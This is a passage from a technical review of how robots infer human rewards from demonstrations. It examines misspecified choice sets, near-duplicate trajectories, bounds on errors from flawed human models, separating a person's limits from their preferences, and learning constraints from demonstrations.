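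Take β = 1 and two equally likely rewards. The person picks *c*, which scores 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second. The only alternative, *d*, scores 0 under the first and 1 under the second.

| Option added to {*c*, *d*} | Its probability under the first reward | Its probability under the second | Belief in the first reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 73.1% | 0.84 bits |
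| A near-copy of *c*, scoring (1, 0) | 42.2% | 21.2% | 66.6% | 0.92 bits |
| A second option like *d*, scoring (0, 1) | 21.2% | 42.2% | 78.8% | 0.75 bits |

If the person could choose only *c* or *d*, each enlarged set includes one option they didn't have. Adding the near-copy makes the learner less confident than it should be, as in the gridworlds of Freedman and colleagues. Adding the second option like *d* makes it more confident than it should be, as in Jonnavittula and Losey's propositions.

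Adding a duplicate of every option would leave the belief at 73.1%, because it doubles the denominator under both rewards. Enlarging the set changes the belief only if the added options differ, as a group, from the existing ones.

### When the person never makes mistakes

As β grows, the probability of the added option approaches 1 under any reward that ranks it best in the set and 0 under every other reward, so the bracket becomes either 0 or 1. Enlarging the set can then rule rewards out, but it cannot change the relative odds of those that remain. Jonnavittula and Losey's propositions hold in this limit, where a near-copy that scores slightly lower than the person's choice has no effect.

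The β needed depends on how close the options are. Suppose a near-copy scores δ less than *c* under some reward, and the other options score too low to matter. Adding the near-copy multiplies the probability of *c* by 1/(1 + exp(−βδ)). With β = 5 and δ = 0.05, that factor is 0.56, so the probability falls by almost half. With β = 100 and the same δ, it falls by less than 1%. A continuous space of trajectories contains near-copies with arbitrarily small δ, so no finite β makes the effect of every near-copy negligible.

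Even without noise, a larger set does not always lower entropy, although it never leaves more rewards. Suppose the larger set rules out exactly one reward that the smaller set keeps, and let *p* be the belief that a learner with the smaller set gives to that reward. If *H* is that learner's entropy and *H*′ is the entropy after ruling the reward out, then

$$H = h(p) + (1-p)H'$$

where *h*(*p*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability *p*. Entropy therefore rises whenever *pH*′ is greater than *h*(*p*). If two equally likely rewards survive, this happens once the discarded reward held more than about 77% of the belief. It cannot happen if all the rewards were equally likely. With an uneven prior it can, as with the coffee robot that started out 90% sure of "spill".

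The guarantee that a learner with too small a set at worst learns nothing also depends on the noiseless limit. Suppose β = 1 and a person can choose between three options, which score (1, 1), (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) under two candidate rewards. The first reward is the true one, and the person picks the first option, which is best under both. A learner that uses the feasible set keeps its belief in the true reward at 50%.

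If the learner leaves out the third option, the choice has a probability of 0.525 under the first reward and 0.731 under the second, so the belief in the true reward falls to 41.8%. If the person makes the same choice ten times, it falls to 3.5%. The missing option would have been attractive under the second reward, so leaving it out removes the evidence against that reward. The learner can therefore learn the wrong reward even when its assumed set contains only options the person could have chosen.

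### What the two studies varied

| | Gridworld experiment (Freedman and colleagues) | Propositions (Jonnavittula and Losey) | Simulated limits (Jonnavittula and Losey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the limit remove the option the person preferred? | No in the A classes, yes in the B classes | It may or may not | Yes, in all four environments |
| Noise | None in the person's choices, but the learner expects some | None in the choices or the learner's model | Simulated people with a range of β |
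| Source of the sets | Random draws from paths that are optimal under some reward | Any sets that contain the person's choice | Limits on sight, timing or control, with assumed sets either complete or built from the demonstrations |

The first row explains much of the difference in regret. By the identity, an unreachable option counts heavily against the true reward only if the person would have taken it, meaning that the limit removed the option they preferred.

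In the example with *c* and *d*, suppose the first reward is the true one and the options now include one scoring (3, 0) that the person could not reach. Belief in the true reward falls from 73.1% to 35.0%, and entropy rises from 0.84 to 0.93 bits. If the unreachable option scores (5, 0) instead, the belief falls to 7.8% and entropy drops to 0.39 bits. Entropy is highest at even odds, which the belief passes through as it moves from the right reward to the wrong one. A learner can therefore look cautious because its belief has moved only partway towards the wrong reward.

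This may be why the B2 learners in the gridworlds tended to be underconfident but still had positive average regret. Jonnavittula and Losey's standard learner assumed the person had far better options than they could manage, so it could become confidently wrong. Entropy alone cannot distinguish these cases, so calling high entropy "risk-averse" can be misleading.

Noise matters because near-copies have no effect without it, but noise alone does not explain the conflict. Jonnavittula and Losey found that the learner with too large a set was overconfident across simulated people with different levels of noise (values of β), so the options in the sets must also have differed between the studies.

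Near-copies could explain the A1 and A2 results only if the extra paths in the larger sets resembled the person's choice more than the paths in the smaller sets did. Random draws do not obviously produce that pattern, since even the smaller set contains the choice itself. Freedman and colleagues do not report β or how similar the paths were, so this explanation remains a guess. Rerunning the grids with larger β would test it. The learners in that experiment started with every reward equally likely, so the pattern should fade as β grows and then reverse.

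### Near-duplicate options

Near-copies cause trouble because the Boltzmann formula counts each one as a separate alternative. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two equally good paths to a goal, one on the left and one on the right. The formula gives each a probability of 50%. Adding two near-copies of the right path lowers the left path's probability to 25%, although the person still faces much the same decision.

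The formula comes from a theory of choice between discrete, distinct options. Robot trajectories form a continuum in which some regions are much more crowded than others. For example, a path through open space has many more neighbours than one squeezed between two obstacles. Bobu and colleagues find that the standard learner infers too little from a demonstration in a crowded region and too much from one in a sparse region. The first error occurs when a near-copy of *c* lowers the belief from 73.1% to 66.6%.

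Their remedy, LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

$$p(\xi \mid \theta) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(R_\theta(\xi)\big)}{\int s(\xi, \bar\xi)\, d\bar\xi}$$

The similarity *s* is largest when two trajectories have the same features, and it decreases along a bell curve as their features differ more. The width of the curve determines how different two trajectories must be to count as separate choices. The method uses the width that best fits the spread of a sample of trajectories.

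If we treat identical options as completely similar and all others as completely different, LESS restores the belief to 73.1% in the second and third rows of the table of added options. It would also help with the assumed sets that Jonnavittula and Losey generate. In the coffee example, 20 copies of each noisy variant diluted the belief in "upright" to 51.8%, and counting identical copies as one option brings it back to 66.2%.

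LESS does not help with options the person could never have chosen. The unreachable option that scores (3, 0) has no near neighbours, so it keeps its full weight and the belief stays at 35.0%.

#### Do people choose this way?

Bobu and colleagues tested the model on 77 people recruited online, who chose a path around an obstacle on a small grid. One group saw one good path on each side, and 47.5% of them went left. The other group, of 37 people, saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The Boltzmann formula predicted that 23% of them would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The observed share was 41%, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

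With only 37 people, the experiment cannot show that LESS is exactly right. Participants also preferred one of the three right-hand paths to the other two, which neither model predicted. And they could see every option on the screen, whereas someone who demonstrates a task has to think of the alternatives.

Bobu and colleagues then used a simulation to test whether a better model of choice leads to better inference. They generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, using eight different true rewards. LESS inferred the reward better than the Boltzmann learner when the simulated people followed LESS, but worse when they followed the Boltzmann formula. The case for LESS therefore depends on people behaving as it predicts.

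In the last experiment, 12 people guided a seven-jointed arm that carried a coffee mug. A computer cannot list every trajectory such an arm could take, so in practice the assumed set is a random sample. The researchers drew ten samples of each size, from 10 to 1,000 trajectories, and measured how much the learned belief varied from one sample to another.

When people had to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent beliefs than the standard learner with samples of up to 100 trajectories. With 300 or more, the two methods were equally consistent. The trend was similar for keeping the mug near the table, but less clear for keeping it away from the person. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, however, LESS was less consistent than the standard learner. They suggest that demonstrations from sparse regions dominate the standard learner's pooled belief, which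 makes it stable whether or not those demonstrations are typical. The true rewards were unknown, so the experiment could measure only consistency, not accuracy.

Freedman and colleagues cite LESS as one of several improvements to models of people, but their experiment uses the plain Boltzmann formula. With LESS, their result for A1 and A2 might have differed.

### How much damage a small error can do

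A wrong set is one of many ways to misdescribe a person. Several papers examine the more general question of whether a nearly correct model of a person guarantees a nearly correct reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that in the worst case, a small error in the model of a person can lead to a large error in the learned reward. They measure the error in the model by its *KL divergence* from the person, which is small when the model gives the person's actual choices nearly the right probabilities. In any task with continuous actions, and for any set of demonstrations, they can construct a person who is as close to the model as we like but for whom the squared error in the learned reward weights is more than half the largest possible.

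The construction makes the person overvalue exactly the actions that appear in the data. In one example, people pick a number between 0 and 1, and those with θ near 0 normally prefer low numbers. One such person also has an extreme preference for numbers in a tiny interval around 1. The interval is too narrow to affect the divergence much, but a learner that sees this person choose 1 infers that θ is near 1. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

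They also prove a more encouraging result:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\text{person} \,\Vert\, \text{model})\big]$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the learned set of weights and θ* the true one. The divergence is computed with the true reward and averaged over the situations the person encounters. The bound requires *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that the log-probability of each action curves downwards in θ by at least *c*. So if increasing a weight makes an action less likely, increasing it further cannot make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks this rule, but the biases they simulated behaved as the bound predicts.

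Their examples are people who misjudge how the world works or care too much about the near future, and they do not analyse wrong sets. But we can apply the bound to a set that is too large by treating a whole demonstration as one choice. Suppose the person follows the Boltzmann formula with the feasible set, and the learner uses the right β with a larger set. By the identity, the learner underestimates the probability of every feasible option by the same factor. The divergence is then

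$$D_{KL} = -\ln P(C_H \mid \theta^*, C_R)$$

where the probability is the share that the learner's model gives to the options the person really had. If the coffee user wants the cup upright and can spill only 0.75 or 1, but the learner assumes all five options, the divergence is 3.83. If the user can spill 0, 0.25 or 0.5 and the learner assumes all five, it is only 0.02. The extra options do little harm in the second case because someone with the true reward would rarely have taken them.

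If the modelled set of choices is too small and the person ever picks something outside it, the model gives that choice a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The bound also fails for the person who could push a robot arm only along a diagonal, because their pushes carry no information about one combination of weights. The theorem assumes strong log-concavity, which rules out such gaps, so it doesn't cover some of the people whose limits matter most.

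Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship with ten people who played a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the learner's model of the player from a near-optimal pilot towards one trained on the players' behaviour, the error in the learned reward fell steadily. This supports modelling what people actually do, although assuming a skilled pilot can be wrong about more than the options the player had.

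#### Guarantees with unlimited data

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask when a learner with unlimited data is certain to find a reward that leads to the right behaviour. For a learner that uses the Boltzmann model, they prove that this requires the person to take the best actions more often than any others in every situation, though the model's probabilities can otherwise be wrong. The formal result also requires the person to take every action at least occasionally, but they expect most sensible algorithms to work without this condition.

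This result gives some theoretical support for distinguishing the A and B classes. Someone who lacks only inferior actions still takes the best one most often, so a learner that overestimates which actions were available to them can still find the right behaviour. If a limit removes the best action in some situation, the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem only partly matches the classes, because it concerns single actions and unlimited data, while they concern whole trajectories and a single demonstration.

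The requirements are stricter if the learned reward must also correctly rank all the inferior behaviours, which matters if the robot cannot carry out the best one. The Boltzmann model then tolerates only a wrong β. A model that assumes perfect choices, as Jonnavittula and Losey's proofs do, tolerates no error, even when the reward only has to identify the best behaviour.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how wrong a reward is instead of asking whether it is right. The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all ways of behaving in the same order, and can be at most 1. For any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, two people can behave almost identically although their rewards are far apart. For example, at β = 1, someone who prefers the left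 of two options by 0.01 picks it 50.2% of the time, while someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.8% of the time. Because these rates are so close, a tiny error in the model can lead the learner to mistake one person for the other.

Small errors in the learner's assumptions about how much the person discounts the future, or about how actions affect the world, can also raise the distance to 0.5, which means the rewards are nearly unrelated. The assumption about how actions affect the world overlaps with the assumed set of feasible trajectories. When a joystick tilts the cup every time it moves the arm, we can say that level trajectories are missing from the feasible set, or that the person's commands have different effects from the ones the learner assumes.

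Skalse and Abate describe their 2024 framework as covering all forms of misspecification, and they cite the work on choice sets as a special case. But the framework requires that the assumed model could have produced the observed behaviour. This excludes cases where a person chooses something the learner considered impossible, which is often how a choice set turns out to be too small.

They also criticise the bound that Hong and colleagues proved. It measures the distance between weights, and two opposite rewards can have very similar weights if both are close to zero. It also assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. The negative results are limited too, because they only show what could happen for some reward, and a designer who can rule out many rewards in advance might avoid the bad cases. Neither side's theorems show how often real people fall into those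 cases.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) provides some evidence on typical errors. In random decision problems and a driving simulation, wrongly assuming that the person was Boltzmann-rational harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person plans only a few steps ahead and so sees a nearby reward but not a better one further away. A learner that assumes this person saw both concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one, or better. Like the shopper with the peanuts, this person never considered the option that the learner thinks they rejected.

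*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies the effects of wrong models together with the problem that several rewards can explain the same behaviour.

### When each piece of advice holds

The advice to assume a large set works best when people's limits rarely affect what they most want to do, as with a skilled operator who cannot perform some clumsy or wasteful movements. The extra options are unattractive under the true reward, and including them helps to rule out rival rewards. A large set also makes it less likely that the person will do something outside it. But the designer should correct for near-duplicates, or the learner's confidence will depend on how many similar trajectories the set happens to contain.

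A small set is safer when the limit may have removed the preferred option, as it does for the coffee user. Suppose the learner's set includes an option that the person couldn't reach, and that option beats the person's choice by *g* under the true reward. The probability of the person's choice under that reward is then at most 1/(1 + exp(β*g*)). With β = 5 and a perfectly level cup, *g* is 0.75 and the probability is at most 2.3%, however many other options the set contains.

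Leaving out feasible options has a milder worst case if the person picks the best option they have. That option is also the best in any smaller set of *n* options that includes it, so its probability under the true reward is at least 1/*n*. One demonstration can therefore reduce the odds of the true reward against a rival by a factor of at most *n*. This protection weakens with repetition, as in the example where ten identical choices brought the belief down to 3.5%, and it does not apply if the person makes a serious mistake. A small set must still include some informative alternatives, and the robot needs a safe way to act while it is unsure.

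A designer doesn't know the true reward, so for each candidate reward they have to ask whether the person could have produced the options it favours. A mistake about an option that no candidate favours will barely affect the result. In the coffee example, the designer mainly needs to know whether the user could have kept the cup level and whether the user could have emptied it.

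## Telling a limit from a preference

A designer who does not know whether the coffee user could have kept the cup level can let the learner estimate this from the user's behaviour. But a limit is only one reason people do worse than a machine could, and the other reasons lead to different conclusions about what they want.

### Five explanations of a poor action

Suppose again that the user spills 0.75 of the cup, that "upright" and "spill" start out equally likely, and that β = 5. The learner's belief in "upright" depends on why the user did not spill less.

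| Why the person did not spill less | How the model changes | Belief in "upright" |
|---|---|---|
| It was impossible | Remove 0, 0.25 and 0.5 from the set | 77.7% |
| It took too much effort | Keep them, but subtract an effort cost equal to the value of a full cup | 72.8% |
| They did not notice the better options | Remove them only when the person overlooks them, here half the time | 65.0% |
| They misjudged how the arm would respond | Score the result they expected, here no spill at all | 99.3% |
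| They slipped | Keep all five options and lower β from 5 to 1 | 37.8% |

Effort leaves an option in the set but makes it less attractive:

$$P(c \mid \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(c) - e(c)\,]\big)$$

Here *e*(*c*) is the effort the option takes, like the effort penalty for pushes on a robot arm. If each of the better options takes half a cup's worth of effort, the belief in "upright" is 42.7%. As the effort grows, the belief approaches 77.7%, its value when the better options are impossible. The two cases still differ, because a person will make a great effort if enough depends on it but can't choose an impossible option whatever the stakes.

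To model attention, the learner averages over the sets *S* that the person might have noticed, each with its own probability π(*S*):

$$P(c \mid \theta) = \sum_S \pi(S)\, P(c \mid \theta, S)$$

A learner can also infer the person's beliefs together with their goal. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for this, in which beliefs depend on the state of the world and actions depend on beliefs and goals. To simplify the calculation, the paper assumes that the person knows their surroundings perfectly, but a learner could not assume this about someone who overlooks options.

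People who misjudge the machine choose well by their own lights and get a result they did not expect. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model them with the usual exponential formula, but calculate the value of each action from the person's beliefs about the machine:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

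In these formulas, *s* is the current state, *a* is the action, and $\hat T$ describes what the person *thinks* will happen next. *V* is the value of continuing from the next state, *s*′. If the coffee user believed their command would keep the cup level, the spill is not evidence against "upright".

An action may look poor because the person slipped, which the standard model already allows for through β. It may also look poor only because the learner lacks a feature that the person cares about.

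### How far corrections fall short

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of people's corrections directly. Eight people who had operated robots remotely before supervised a simulated arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. They were in control for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 time steps in the 24 runs.

The researchers also trained a near-optimal policy for each task and used its value estimates to score each action. The score is the number of steps needed to reach the goal after that action, divided by the number needed after the best action, so the best possible score is 1. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16. In 83.0% of the periods when a person had control, the arm approached the goal more slowly than the near-optimal policy would have, and in 30.1% it moved further from success. Even so, the person's action was better than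 the robot's in 52–70% of corrections.

The average of 3.16 needs some caution. A single wrong movement usually takes only a few steps to undo, so a large ratio probably comes from moments close to the goal, serious mistakes such as dropping an object, or errors in the value estimates. Some corrections may also have been part of a different but workable plan. The trained robot sometimes solved a task differently from the person, for example by grasping an object from the other side.

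The study does not establish why the corrections fell short. Participants could use their device to move the arm's hand in three directions and open or close the gripper, but not to rotate the hand. Some of the shortfall could therefore come from the interface, and some from effort, attention, misjudgement or slips. A learner that treated the whole shortfall as preference would infer that people like slow and roundabout movements.

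The method in the paper avoids this problem because the robot has a separate reward for completing the task, which it can use to judge how good the corrections were. A robot that has to learn the reward from corrections cannot do this. The method adds a small bonus to actions that people took during corrections, which encourages the robot to explore them, but it does not assume that they were the best available. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods, with about 30% less human effort.

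### Inferring the reward and the set together

Such a robot can instead treat the feasible set as a second unknown and apply Bayes' rule to both:

$$P(\theta, C \mid c) \;\propto\; P(c \mid \theta, C)\; P(C \mid \theta)\; P(\theta)$$

For now, suppose that a person's options do not depend on what they want, so that $P(C \mid \theta)$ is simply $P(C)$. Let *q* be the prior probability that the coffee user can spill only 0.75 or 1, with the remaining probability on all five options. At *q* = 0.5, a spill of 0.75 leads to these beliefs:

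| | Can spill only 0.75 or 1 | Can spill any of the five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the cup upright | 63.6% | 1.4% | 65.0% |
| Wants to spill | 18.2% | 16.8% | 35.0% |

The demonstration gives the learner evidence about the person's ability as well as their wishes. The learner's belief that the person is limited has risen from 50% to 82%, because someone who could choose any of the five options would rarely end at 0.75.

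The belief in "upright" still depends heavily on the prior. It is 65% at *q* = 0.5, and falls to 50% at about *q* = 0.25 and 31% at *q* = 0.1. A designer who thinks such limits are rare will therefore build a learner that usually misreads the people who have them, at least after one demonstration.

More demonstrations can correct this. At *q* = 0.1, three identical spills raise the belief in "upright" from 31% to 84%. The learner that was certain all five options were available instead became surer of "spill" with each repetition. Under most of the remaining explanations, someone who wanted to spill would have emptied the cup at least once in three attempts, while a limited person who wanted it upright would often produce the same spill three times.

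This works only if the limit is permanent. Suppose the person can always spill any of the five shares, but on each attempt has an independent 10% chance of overlooking the three better ones. One spill again gives 31%, but three spills give 8%. Overlooking the better options three times in a row is very unlikely, so the learner concludes that the person wants to spill. A learner that treats a lasting limit as a series of lapses will wrongly draw the same conclusion.

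### The set that explains everything

The joint learner did well because its list contained only two possible sets, one of which was correct. If the list also included a set in which spilling 0.75 was the only thing the person could do, that set would fit the demonstration perfectly under every reward, as would any set whose only option is what the person did.

A learner that chooses the set by likelihood alone will always pick this set, so its belief in "upright" stays at 50%. A prior over the sets helps at first but does not remove the problem. If the three sets start out equally likely, one demonstration raises the belief in "upright" to 55.7%. After ten identical demonstrations, the learner assigns 96% probability to the person having had only one option, and its belief in "upright" has fallen to 51.9%.

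The same ambiguity exists between limits and rewards in general. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, study shoppers who consider only some of the products on sale. They prove that if the products each shopper considers stay the same when prices change, and everyone prefers more money to less, an economist can always describe the same purchases as the choices of people who considered everything. The description gives each ignored product a utility so low that the shopper would never choose it.

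In the coffee example, a person who wants the cup upright but can only choose a spill of 0.75 or 1 will choose exactly like someone who can spill any amount, strongly dislikes spills below 0.75, and slightly prefers 0.75 to 1. No number of demonstrations with the same options would tell these two people apart.

Bhattacharya and Martin show that they don't need to tell a limit from a preference to calculate how much money would compensate shoppers for a change in prices. The shoppers go on choosing from their old sets, so both descriptions give the same answer. But a robot usually has more options than its teacher, so the two descriptions can require different actions. The robot should deliver a full cup if the person is limited, and spill 0.75 if the strange preference is real.

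### What breaks the tie

The learner can separate the explanations by watching the same person do tasks whose goals it already knows. Suppose the learner starts out considering the three sets above equally likely, and the designer asks the coffee user to empty a cup. They empty it, so 0.75 cannot have been their only option. The designer then asks for a full cup, and the user spills 0.75. The learner's belief that the user can spill only 0.75 or 1 rises to 98%. When it now interprets the original demonstration, its belief in "upright" is 77.4% instead of 55.7%, almost the same as with the true set.

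Both requests were necessary. Emptying the cup is weak evidence of whether a person is limited, because a limited person and an unlimited one would both usually manage it. If the person spilled 0.75 after a request for a full cup, that result on its own would mean they might be unable to do anything else.

Reddy and colleagues use calibration tasks of this kind to estimate what people believe about a machine. With a single task, a similar problem arises. A person who believes that every action leads straight to the goal would be happy with any action, so this absurd belief explains whatever they do. Several tasks with different goals rule it out, because the same action cannot lead straight to all of them. The researchers can also require that the person expects only what the machine could really do.

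In simulated grids, the learner's estimates of the person's beliefs improved as the number of calibration tasks grew. With these estimates, it could recover rewards from demonstrations that misled a standard method. A variant that estimated the beliefs and the reward together did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues connect this result to Armstrong and Mindermann's (2017) theoretical analysis of how hard it is to infer a person's rationality and preferences from behaviour alone.

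They also tested the method with 12 people playing a spacecraft-landing game with nine possible landing sites. The model that best explained the players' actions ran more slowly than the real game. The researchers then used this model to assist the players. The system worked out where each player seemed to expect the craft to go next, then chose the action that would bring it closest to that point in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

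The result does not prove that players believed the game was slower than it was. Someone who understood the physics but could not react quickly enough would also have played better in a slower game. On average, players made 18 actions a minute without assistance and 84 with it, so slow reactions or difficult controls may account for part of the fitted belief. The model can be useful for assistance even if the mistakes had a different cause.

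A learner can sometimes tell a limit from a preference without knowing the person's goals. If the same person tilts a full cup, an empty cup and a box of pencils by the same amount, a single limit explains all three, while a preference would need a separate reason for each. This evidence depends on the tasks having goals that call for different behaviour, because a learner that watched someone carry ten full cups would learn little more than it did from the first.

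A designer can identify some of a person's limits from the interface before the person does anything. If a joystick has no command for rotating the robot's wrist, and nothing else can rotate it, the designer can remove trajectories that need that rotation from the set the person could have chosen. The interface is less useful for identifying limits of attention, because the person may have forgotten a command that it offers.

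Changing the situation can help separate the remaining explanations. Pointing out a better option should help someone who overlooked it. Letting the person practise should help someone who misjudged the arm, and raising the stakes may persuade someone to try harder. If the person still fails to keep the cup level after all this, a physical or technical limit becomes more likely.

### Learning constraints from demonstrations

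Separate work in robotics uses demonstrations to infer which behaviours are forbidden or impossible. It usually treats the reward as known and the set of available behaviours as unknown, which is the reverse of reward learning.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a model of the task that allows too much. They look for the constraints *C* that make the demonstrations most probable:

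$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{\prod_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} \exp R(\xi)}{Z(C)^N}$$

$Z(C)$ is the total weight of the trajectories that the constraints allow, and *N* is the number of demonstrations. The reward is fixed, so the numerator does not change unless a constraint rules out a demonstration. The best constraints therefore remove as much weight as possible from the denominator without ruling out any demonstration.

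With no restriction on *C*, the best answer forbids everything that the demonstrators did not do. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this and suggest limiting the search to plausible constraints, penalising large sets of constraints, or adding one constraint at a time and stopping early. Their algorithm uses the last method. At each step, it forbids one state, action or feature, choosing the one whose prohibition removes the most remaining probability. It stops when the fit, measured by KL divergence, no longer improves by more than a threshold.

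We can run the algorithm on one demonstration of the coffee task, assuming that the reward is "upright":

| Option ruled out | Probability of spilling 0.75 afterwards | Improvement in fit |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.7% | – |
| 0 | 5.9% | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 20.9% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 77.7% | 1.31 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.25 |

The algorithm finds the person's limit in three steps. With a threshold of 0.1, which Scobee and Sastry used in their experiments, it would then take a fourth step and also rule out emptying the cup, which the person could easily have done. A higher threshold would prevent this, as would a larger sample of demonstrations, if the person emptied the cup in at least one of them.

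Their experiments showed the same sensitivity. In a simulated 9-by-9 grid, very low thresholds with fewer than ten demonstrations produced many false constraints. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm found the constraints that affected behaviour. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because nobody heading for that goal would have moved that way anyway. Missing a constraint like this does little harm to reward learning, since the constraint doesn't change what people do.

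They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor they divided into one-foot squares. They first learned the reward from people walking through the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm then identified the obstacle from the new paths, but it also marked three squares that were not part of it. Doing the same for someone with a restricted interface would require learning the reward from demonstrations without the restriction, and such demonstrations may not exist.

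#### Cheaper paths that nobody took

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, reason from what a good demonstrator left undone. If a trajectory would have cost less than the demonstration and obeyed all the known rules, it must have broken an unknown one. Their method generates many such trajectories and divides the space of possible constraints into cells. Let *O*(*z*) be 1 if cell *z* is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. The method looks for values that satisfy

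$$\sum_{z \in \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0, \qquad \sum_{z \in \text{cheaper trajectory}} O(z) \ge 1$$

Every cell on a demonstration is safe, and every trajectory that would have scored better on the task must cross at least one forbidden cell. In a 5-by-5 grid, the safe cells from four demonstrations left 256 possible forbidden regions. Also using the better-scoring trajectories reduced the number to three. No further task could show which of the three was correct, because every better-scoring path through one of the two uncertain cells also went through the other.

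A long trajectory gives little information about *where* the violation occurred. The method therefore changes only a short part of the demonstration, so that just a few cells could be responsible. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) uses the same idea. Chou and colleagues prove that even then, the learner can be certain only about states near the edge of a forbidden region. A trajectory that goes deeper has to cross other forbidden states first, and any of them could explain why the demonstrator avoided it.

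The argument assumes that people would have taken a lower-cost trajectory if they could. Chou and colleagues relaxed this assumption for real people in a driving simulator. They treated a trajectory as certainly forbidden only if its cost was less than 90% of the demonstration's, and gradually lowered the probability that it was forbidden as its cost approached the demonstration's. Corrections averaged 3.16 in *Q-OIL*, which suggests that a 10% allowance would often be far too small for them, although the two studies measure quality differently.

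#### Why the reward has to be known

Both methods would give a different answer if the designer supplied the wrong reward. If the coffee user wants to spill, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm first rules out emptying the cup. This constraint alone raises the probability of spilling 0.75 from 20.5% to 71.8%. The learner would conclude that the person wanted to empty the cup but could not.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the general problem that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Methods in this field therefore usually assume that the reward is observable and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's formulation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes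 a version that subtracts a penalty for each constraint, where a setting α determines the size of the penalty.

The penalty prevents the learner from forbidding everything, but it cannot replace knowledge of the reward. In the coffee example, "upright" needs three constraints to reach 77.7%, while "spill" needs one to reach 71.8%. If the penalty is more than about 0.04 per constraint on the log-probability, the learner prefers "spill". The number of constraints each explanation needs depends on which ones the designer has listed, so the result would change if the designer described the joystick's limit as a single constraint, "cannot spill less than 0.75".

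Some methods estimate both limits and preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) looks for constraints that would make each demonstration locally optimal, and can also estimate unknown parts of the cost function. It keeps track of all the constraints consistent with the data, which is safer than choosing one when several fit. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) is a more recent example of research in this area.

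### Does the constraint belong to the person or the task?

A robot can find a constraint without learning whether it should obey it. Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behaviour that is either infeasible or prohibited. In their example, a general model of a car allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular driver never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of the engine. Their method treats both as the same kind of constraint, which is enough to predict how this car will move on this road.

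A robot that learns from a driver has to distinguish the driver's preferences from the limits of the driver's car. It should obey the speed limit as the driver does, but if it has a stronger engine, it can accelerate faster. Similarly, a robot arm may watch someone who always tilts a cup of coffee because they can't hold it level, and always steers it around a laptop because they don't want to risk a spill. If the robot treats both habits as preferences, it will tilt the cup too and spill the coffee, and if it treats both as limits, it may carry the coffee over the laptop.

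Seeing the same constraint in several tasks does not show whether it is a limit or a preference. Chou and colleagues use constraints that recur across tasks to find rules of the environment, such as the need to avoid the scene of an accident. But a person's weak wrist can also constrain them in several tasks. Chou and colleagues' method can attribute the constraints it finds to the environment because it assumes the limits on the demonstrator's controls are already known.

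Comparing different people or interfaces is more informative. If people with different joysticks all avoid the laptop, they are probably following a rule of the task. If only the users of one joystick tilt the cup, the joystick is probably the cause. This comparison can fail if everyone shares the limit, as the participants did when Jonnavittula and Losey linked the arm's movement to its rotation.

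### Consideration sets in economics

Economists call the options a buyer takes into account the *consideration set*. They usually see only what people bought, so they may not be able to tell whether an unsold product was unattractive or unnoticed. In 1977, Charles Manski included unobserved sets in a general model of choice that has the same structure as the average over *S* above. To estimate both parts of that average, researchers have to assume something about preferences, attention or how the available options vary.

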